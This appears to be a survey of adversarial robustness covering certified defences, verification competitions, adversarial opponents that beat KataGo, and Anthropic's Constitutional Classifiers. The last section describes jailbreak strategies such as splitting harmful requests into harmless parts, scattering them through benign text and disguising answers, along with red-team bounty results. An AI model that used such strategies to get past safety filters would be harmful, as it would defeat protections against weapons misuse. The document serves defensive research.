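| Certified radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
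| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.0 |

A later variant, denoised smoothing, removes the noise from each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) presents it as a practical way to avoid training a classifier from scratch. Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, suit this well because they are trained to remove Gaussian noise from images. The denoiser and the classifier together count as f, so the theorem covers the pair without a new proof. In 2022, a group led by Nicholas Carlini combined a ready-made diffusion model with a ready-made classifier and certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. The increase from the 49% above came entirely from a higher p.

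### The cost of more pixels

Smoothing is much weaker when the attacker may change every pixel. An ImageNet picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, whose square root is 388. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers a change of only 0.42/255 to every value, less than the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. Certifying a change of 8/255 to every value would take a radius of 12.2. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all got the same label, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white.

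Changing the type of noise does not remove the problem. In 2020, Avrim Blum and colleagues proved that any noise that certifies a per-value budget ε for every possible base classifier must grow roughly in proportion to ε√d, where d is the number of values. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes a series of such negative results. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proposes splitting an image into two smaller ones and smoothing each separately, which eases the limit but does not remove it.

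Cohen and colleagues partly answered worries about dimension by pointing out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224-pixel image produces a 56-pixel image with a quarter of the noise, so σ can be four times as large in the bigger image without making it less legible than the smaller one. This exactly offsets the growth in √d. If neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, higher resolution therefore need not worsen the per-pixel guarantee, but it doesn't improve it either.

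### Bounding a network layer by layer

Formal verification instead works from the network's weights, needs no random samples and handles per-pixel budgets directly. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values each pixel may take, from x − ε to x + ε. It computes the lowest and highest value each unit in the first layer could have, uses those ranges to bound the second layer, and continues to the output. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no attack within the budget can succeed.

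The bounds are usually too wide. Suppose a pixel value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units in the first layer each copy it, and a unit in the second layer subtracts one copy from the other. The difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, this excess width can grow until the method fails to certify images whose predicted label no attack could change.

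Better verifiers track how each unit depends on the input, and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. When the bounds don't determine whether a unit's input is positive, the verifier examines both cases separately, so k such units can produce up to 2ᵏ combinations. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that exact verification is NP-complete even for simple properties, so no known algorithm is efficient on every network.

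Researchers can also train a network to be easy to verify. Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimizes a lower bound. Oddly, crude intervals produce better networks than tighter bounds do. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite one explanation, that tighter bounds make the training loss discontinuous and harder to minimize. The best current methods mix the two kinds of training. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimizes

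α · (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) · (loss under attack)

where α sets the balance. Progress has been slower than the literature suggests. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned the competing methods equally carefully, the gains of recent years turned out to be much smaller than published comparisons implied, especially for larger budgets.

### The verification competition

Since 2020, an annual competition has tested verifiers on common hardware. For each question, the verifier is given a network and a property, and must prove the property or find an input that violates it within a time limit. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

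Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The organizers recorded no wrong answers from it, and only one from the winner. Another tool, NeuralSAT, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, although it had finished second the year before. A verifier's proofs are only as reliable as its code, which may have bugs. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that other programs can check.

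Rounding causes a subtler difficulty, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network computes with rounded ones. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. The 2026 rules fixed a reference computer environment for checking counterexamples, which makes the judging repeatable but does not remove the mismatch between exact and rounded arithmetic.

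The 94% is the share of the chosen questions that the verifier could settle, and most of the networks were small. The ones for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. Two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, had fewer than 80,000 weights each and were tested with a budget of only 1/255. The competition included a full-size ImageNet network with 138 million weights, but with just 18 questions, some of which allowed a change to only one pixel. Research on tighter bounds often uses even smaller networks. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), for example, includes networks with about 170,000, 420,000 and 1.05 million weights.

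### Certified and measured accuracy

For the competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP, which Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and budget per value | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
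| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 can be compared with those on the RobustBench leaderboard, which uses the same threat model. The best certified accuracy in the table is 35.49%, while the best robust accuracy measured on the leaderboard is 73.71%. More computing time would barely narrow the gap, because the certified network would reach only 36.83% even if every undecided image were settled in its favour. That network also classifies 57.19% of unaltered images correctly, which is less than the leaderboard's best network achieves under attack.

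The two figures describe different networks, so they are not lower and upper bounds on the robustness of either one. The leaderboard network may be nearly as robust as it looks, but Melis and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks are generally hard to verify. Someone who chooses the certified network gives up a lot of likely performance in exchange for a guarantee.

At 2/255, the verifier is a large part of the problem. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but more than twice as many undecided images. If all of those images were safe, the wide network's robust accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the standard network. The wide network may well be more robust, but we can't determine this with today's tools.

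The smoothing results do not belong in this comparison because they cover attacks limited by total Euclidean change. An accuracy of 71% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 on ImageNet cannot be ranked against 35.49% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

### Whether the certified region is the right one

The main objection to certificates is that they cover the wrong changes. The phishing sites mentioned earlier used cropped, masked and blurred images to get past a detector, and such changes can easily fall far outside any certified radius. Even shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can move it a long way in Euclidean distance without changing its meaning. A certificate also guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same, not that it is correct.

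Several competition benchmarks try to certify more meaningful changes. One covers camera movement in indoor scenes, but the movements are only around a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree. Another uses a generative network to produce slanted handwritten digits and certifies a classifier on every image the network can produce from a small range of settings. The guarantee applies to real handwriting only to the extent that the network imitates it correctly.

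Language raises the same difficulty. One benchmark for chatbot safety filters represents a sentence and each of its paraphrases as a list of 30 numbers. The task is to take the smallest box that contains all these lists and prove that the filter classifies every point in the box the same way. But the box may miss other paraphrases and include sentences with different meanings. *Adversarial robustness of artificial intelligence* (Bungert, Higham and Thesing, 2026) introduces work by Marco Casadio and colleagues on measuring this mismatch between a geometric region and the meaning it represents.

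The advantage of a certificate, even a narrow one, is that it also holds against future attacks. Cohen and colleagues wanted to escape what they called the "cat-and-mouse game" of defences and stronger attacks. MeanSparse lost its apparent lead on CIFAR-10 once someone designed an attack for it, whereas no future attack within 8/255 can push the certified network's accuracy below 35.49%, barring an error in the verifier or in rounding. But few people would accept a classifier that mislabels 43% of ordinary photographs to get this guarantee, and attackers can still make other kinds of changes.

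The objection is much weaker for systems with a few inputs that have a physical meaning. One of the competition's oldest benchmarks, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units and five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft. A property might cover every combination of inputs within stated ranges, which describe situations engineers care about. The networks are also small enough for verifiers to handle under a limit of about two minutes per question.

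## KataGo: a superhuman Go program beaten by adversarial opponents

A verifier can check an aircraft-avoidance network with five inputs, but Go has about 10^172 possible positions, too many to check, so a Go program's robustness has to come from how it learns. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when this research began, became far stronger than any person by playing against itself. In 2022, researchers nevertheless trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though amateurs could beat that opponent.

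### Self-play and the hope of robustness

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo's neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo uses these outputs to search through likely continuations before each move. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move.

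KataGo trains by playing against itself. Each update shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search rated highest, and its estimates of who will win towards the actual results. The improved network then makes the next search better.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Go should be a favourable setting for robustness. The goal is exact, and an attacker can only make legal moves. KataGo could also lose some strength and still be superhuman. With 4,096 visits its estimated rating is above 5,100, on a scale where the highest human rating was 3,877 and a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. And since one player's gain is the other's loss, every training game already pits KataGo against an opponent that is trying to win.

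Theory also gives some reason to expect self-play to produce players that are hard to exploit. In a two-player zero-sum game, idealized forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, this strategy is to choose each move at random a third of the time. Simpler forms of self-play may never converge, because a player that keeps learning to beat its last move can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger.

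### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The adversary started from random weights and learned in much the same way as KataGo, with two changes. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would not imitate KataGo, and its search predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network. A random player almost never beats a superhuman one, so the adversary first played early versions of KataGo, then later versions with increasing amounts of search.

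The first adversary won on something close to a technicality. KataGo without search passed too early, the adversary passed in reply, and the game ended with the adversary ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Wang and colleagues patched KataGo with a fixed rule to prevent this and trained a second adversary. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

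The adversary does not play Go well. Amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. By Czarnecki's argument, such rock-paper-scissors patterns should be rare at KataGo's level of skill.

Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player that weak should have won no games. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone.

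A match in July 2026 gives a sense of how large KataGo's advantage over humans is. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and he won it by avoiding fights and securing territory.

### The ring of stones

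Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. In the attack on KataGo, the adversary places a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, which have few liberties and no way to escape. Instead, it plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the ring's last liberty and captures it. The ring is usually large enough that losing it decides the game.

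People who know the trick can defend against it easily. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal signals on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether the ring was closed. The signals were similar up to the 25th layer, then diverged sharply in a few features of the 26th.

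David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that the network's design caused the vulnerability. KataGo uses convolutional layers, in which each point on the board receives information only from its neighbours. Such a network could learn to judge whether a group is safe by passing information from stone to stone. This method works for ordinary groups but fails on large rings, where it might count the same liberties more than once. The other programs vulnerable to the attack are also convolutional, or probably are.

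### Three defences

To fix the weakness, Wu began training KataGo on it in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started from hand-built positions with a cyclic attack under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training the adversary won 47% of games against the May 2023 version of KataGo playing with 4,096 visits.

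Tseng and colleagues then trained two new adversaries against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The cyclic adversary used a ring again, while the gift adversary used a new attack in which KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones. The natural reply is to take one stone back, but that would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The delay brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training, and the cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the gift adversary's from 91% to zero. A third adversary, which also used a ring, then won 75% of games against the May 2024 version.

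By the researchers' count, training KataGo took 41,511 days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip. The third adversary took 9% as much compute, including all the earlier training it built on. Its last stage took 293 chip-days, or 0.7% of KataGo's total.

In the second defence, they automated the contest. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, with ordinary self-play making up 82% of the games, and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With enough search, the final version beat every adversary it had trained against, but the next adversary still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

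That adversary had practised against every intermediate version, an advantage most attackers would lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more without access to those versions. These adversaries won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. Repeated rounds clearly made attacks harder for an outsider, but it is difficult to say how much harder, since the original 2022 adversary also made little progress for several hundred chip-days before its win rate suddenly jumped.

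The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play, and the original version won 66% of its games against the hardened one. Tseng and colleagues had expected no fundamental trade-off between average and worst-case play in Go, and there may be none, but in practice greater robustness came with lower average performance, much as it does in image classifiers.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested Wu's explanation by replacing the convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which can pass information between any two parts of the board. They trained it from scratch by self-play. It reached the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professionals. The 2022 adversary, which had never played against a transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

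| Version of KataGo | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of its victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
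| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, outsider | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, outsider | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the transformer itself was trained for only 563 chip-days, while adapting the old adversary to it took 409 chip-days.

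All the new adversaries except the gift adversary won with a cyclic attack, which relies on a ring of stones. The attacks differed in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A person who can beat one cyclic attack can beat nearly all of them, but KataGo needed new training for each variation.

Over the nine rounds, training against known attacks took 282 chip-days, while searching for new ones took 5,114. A defender who could find attacks with less compute could therefore train against many more of them, although the same methods would also help attackers.

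### What remains of the explanations

The transformer result rules out convolution as the sole cause, although Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper transformer might do better. They now suspect self-play. A program that plays only itself is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge in the same way. But Wu's training included many such positions, and KataGo still failed on new variations, so a lack of examples cannot be the whole explanation. The network also seems to generalize too little from each example.

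The gift attack may have a different cause. A reader's comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the defence study, suggests that the damage comes too many moves later for the network to detect it in advance. If so, more search should help, and the gift attack does become less effective as visits increase, whereas the best cyclic attacks still work at 65,536 visits.

A design that mixes convolutional and transformer layers has since had some success. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated the two, which reduced what they call the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91%. They measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, so they tested only against an old attack, and the defence using Wu's hand-built positions also passed that test. KataGo gained transformer networks in summer 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers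 are here*, a post from a company that sells game analysis, reports that they misread complicated fights less often. This is an improvement in ordinary play, and the earlier results give no reason to assume that it extends to a newly trained adversary.

### Attacks on what an agent observes

KataGo's opponents beat it with legal moves, without altering its board input. Most earlier attacks on trained policies corrupted the agent's observations, as someone could do by tampering with a robot's sensors. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) examines this threat for wind farms. Such attacks require access to the agent's inputs, whereas a hostile opponent only has to act in the same environment.

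In 2022, Li-Cheng Lan and colleagues showed that adding two well-chosen moves to the board could make KataGo play badly when it used little search. Wang and colleagues objected that an attacker able to choose KataGo's moves could simply make it resign.

The standard model of corrupted observations is the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. It adds an adversary ν to the ordinary process. When the true state is s, the agent receives ν(s), which may differ from s by at most ε in each value, and chooses its action from π(·|ν(s)). The reward and the next state still depend on the true state. The designer wants a policy that solves

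max over π of min over ν of E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], with aₜ drawn from π(·|ν(sₜ))

For a fixed policy, the adversary's task is a reinforcement learning problem in which its reward is the agent's reward multiplied by −1. Attackers can therefore train an adversary by trial and error, as they did in Go. The effects of such an attack can build up over time, unlike those of an attack on a single photograph. For example, a false sensor reading that does a walking robot no immediate harm may put it off balance ten steps later.

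Many defences only try to keep the agent's action nearly the same at each step. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, propose a method called Advis that estimates the long-run damage from runs the agent has already recorded. For each recorded state, Advis uses methods such as interval bounds to limit how far corrupted observations could shift the policy's output. It then computes an approximate worst-case probability for the recorded action, as low as possible if the action turned out well and as high as possible if it turned out badly. Finally, it multiplies the total reward of each run by

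the product, over all steps, of (worst-case probability of the action) / (probability when recorded)

If a good run has a ratio of 0.8 at each of ten steps, its weight is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The average of the weighted rewards estimates how well the policy would do under attack, and training can raise this average along with the ordinary reward. Over long runs the weights tend to become extremely small or extremely large, so Andam and colleagues use short stretches of each run and increase ε gradually.

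They tested Advis and five other defences on three simulated robots, using 2,328 trained attackers for each agent. Earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. The table compares Advis with whichever other defence had the highest reward against its worst attacker.

| Simulated robot and ε | Advis, no attack | Advis, worst attack | Best rival, no attack | Best rival, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
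| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 4,781 | 4,111 | 4,054 | 4,028 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 3,555 | 1,129 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,627 | 2,155 | 5,781 | 1,624 |

The lead on HalfCheetah is 2%, well within the variation between runs. On the other two robots, the gains are larger, but the reward without an attack is lower, and the worst attacker still removes 40% to 53% of the reward. Another defence, WocaR-RL, earned a reward of 5,666 on HalfCheetah without an attack and a negative reward against its worst attacker.

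Andam and colleagues also found that the strongest attackers against one defence were rarely the strongest against another. Testing against a small, fixed set of attackers can therefore make a fragile agent look robust, as testing against the original adversary did with the retrained KataGo.

### What carries over from Go

The KataGo studies show that superhuman average performance is not enough for robustness, but one counterexample cannot show how common such weaknesses are. Adam Gleave and colleagues had found related failures in 2020, when they used adversarial opponents to beat simulated humanoid robots, though those robots were well below human skill. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) searched for football situations in which a trained agent did much worse than a reference player. The failures he found included mistakes over offside.

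Tseng and colleagues go further and conclude that if robustness is this hard in a closed game with exact rules, it will probably be harder in open-ended tasks. This assumes that Go is an easy case, but in some respects it is a hard one. An attacker has a hundred or more moves to steer the game into a strange position, and a single captured group can decide the game. A Go program also has to keep playing, whereas a chatbot can refuse a request and a robot can sometimes stop and call for help.

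KataGo is also free to download and its weights are fixed, so an attacker can practise against it indefinitely. A company that runs its model on its own servers can limit suspicious use and update the model once an attack appears. These measures offer limited protection, because Pelrine learned the strategy from games against one copy of KataGo and used it to beat programs he had no special access to.

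Board size also matters. The ring and gift attacks worked only on boards of at least 11 × 11, and KataGo plays close to perfectly on 8 × 8. Full-sized Go is too large for perfect play, so some weaknesses must exist, but researchers found them with surprisingly little effort. KataGo also makes errors in some much simpler positions. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) matched it against an exact solver on endgame puzzles, and KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of the matches. Most real tasks, like full-sized Go, involve too many situations for any system to handle all of them perfectly.

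An attack is also easy to define in Go because each game has a clear winner and loser. In cooperative tasks, however, an adversary rewarded for its partner's failure can refuse to do its share. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a coin-collecting game in which every agent scored zero against such an adversary, so the scores revealed nothing about the agents' own weaknesses. The paper therefore requires the adversary to act rationally while exposing its partner's mistakes.

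Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that transfers to other settings. A system is "human-robust" if it makes no disastrous mistake that a person of ordinary skill would reliably avoid. None of the defended versions of KataGo met this standard. Tseng and colleagues suggest training a system against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of itself, as DeepMind did for the video game StarCraft. *GPT-Red* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models by training an attacker against several defending models at once. This made the attacks more varied, whereas attackers trained against a model that was not itself learning worked mainly on that model.

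## Constitutional Classifiers: filtering out jailbreaks of language models

Unlike a game of Go, an attack on a chatbot has no exact rules or clear winner. Companies train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the chatbot to help anyway. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has developed filters against jailbreaks, called Constitutional Classifiers, and has paid outsiders to try to get past them.

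### No distance and no right answer

An attacker who alters an image has a budget ε, a correct label y and a loss L to maximize. Nobody has a good equivalent of any of these for text. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that measures such as the number of edits don't capture meaning. Adding one "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while rewording the whole sentence can leave its meaning intact. For images, the budget also keeps the label correct, because a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. An attacker prompting a language model has no reason to stay close to any starting text, because a working recipe for a chemical weapon is dangerous whatever prompt produced it. Researchers therefore almost always let the attacker write anything.

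For language models, the correct label y becomes a judgement about harm. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this is one reason attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on pixels, which are also unsolved. People disagree about what is harmful, and a non-expert can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Companies also set different rules. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A bad score may then reflect a design choice rather than weak resistance to attack.

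Without an agreed measure of harm, an attacking program has to maximize a substitute for L, such as the probability that the model's reply opens with words of agreement. Text also comes in discrete tokens, so the program cannot take the small steps that PGD takes through pixel values. In early 2025, skilled people still found better attacks than programs did. With image classifiers, researchers can check a test by running the attack with no limit on how much it changes the image. The attack should always succeed, because it can swap in a different picture, so a failure means the test is faulty. This check is unreliable for language models, because automated attacks often failed with no limit on the prompt, even against undefended models. A defence may therefore survive an automated attack only because the attack is weak.

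Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. These judges make mistakes, and attackers can fool them too. If a defence uses a filter that resembles the judge, the two will miss the same attacks, so the defence will look more effective than it is. A test also has to measure usefulness, because a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing every request.

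Rando and colleagues discuss an argument that jailbreaks might be an easier problem than attacks on image classifiers, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers, whatever the context, while an image classifier has to label every picture correctly. But a user can break a harmful request into questions that are each harmless, so it is hard even to define what "never giving the answer" would mean.

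### Written rules and two filters

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focused on stopping universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of dangerous questions in one field. A novice trying to make a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a single lucky answer is of limited use.

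The filters start from a constitution, a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers for every category. Other programs translate and rephrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. Anthropic adds harmless material from contractors and trains two classifiers on all of it. If a new danger appears, the company can add a rule and generate new examples.

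One classifier checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The classifier can't wait for the complete answer because users see the text as it is written.

Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get it to answer ten forbidden questions. None got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

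Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports results for a more lenient version of the filters. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant. Running the model with the filters took 23.7% more compute.

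A week-long public demonstration in February 2025 was a harder test. The 339 participants who passed at least one of its eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, and Anthropic judged one of their strategies to be universal. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, advantages that attackers would normally lack. The grader, a version of Claude, refused to grade about 1% of the submissions.

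### Whole exchanges, two stages and probes

The two filters shared a weakness, because each examined only one side of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scatter a request through harmless-looking material or get the model to disguise its answer. Two of these attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other, so a successful attacker gets help from a much less able model. But the gap between the two lower scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less, which is worrying.

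The 2026 system replaces the two filters with an exchange classifier, which examines the answer together with the prompt that led to it. On its own, this took 50% more compute than the separate filters. To reduce compute, the system screens all traffic with a lighter classifier and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. The lighter classifier's flags alone never cause a refusal, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

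In the final version, the classifier that needs less computation is a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score z. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

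Training the probe is awkward because each example has only one label, for the whole exchange. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token t by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

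Here z̄ₜ is the average score over the latest 16 tokens, which prevents one odd word from getting an answer flagged. The constant τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If three points in a dangerous answer score −4, −4 and 3, the last one gets 99.8% of the weight, so the probe is barely penalised for rating the first two as harmless. In a harmless answer, a high score at any point gets most of the weight, so the probe is penalised heavily for it.

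When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score is

0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier testing, combining a probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with the classifier's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. However, Rando and colleagues recall that newer attacks defeated similar methods once used to detect adversarial images.

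### What the testers found

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each stage of the design, trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of the questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Compute (separate filters = 100) |
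|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system went through about 1,700 hours of testing. One participant found a high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours, but nobody got it to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. A single discovery is weak evidence for a rate. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the separate filters, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 discoveries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude, and the questions and bounties changed over time.

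The two-stage version without a probe looked equally safe in the bounty programme, where no attack got answers to all eight questions. But expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The lack of a universal jailbreak in the final row may therefore partly reflect who tested that system.

The often-quoted 40-fold saving in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most of any design in the table. The saving is about 29-fold relative to the separate filters. Anthropic estimates that the filter adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, which is low enough to leave the filter on all the time.

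### False alarms over ten million conversations

The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the filter ran in the background. It includes everything the system flagged, including any real attempts at misuse, so the false alarm rate was at most 0.05%. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage.

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when real attacks are rare. If 100 out of ten million conversations are serious attempts to get help with a weapon, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly stops 0.05% of the rest would stop 95 real attempts and about 5,000 other conversations.

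| | Conversations | Stopped | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 5,000 | about 9,994,900 |

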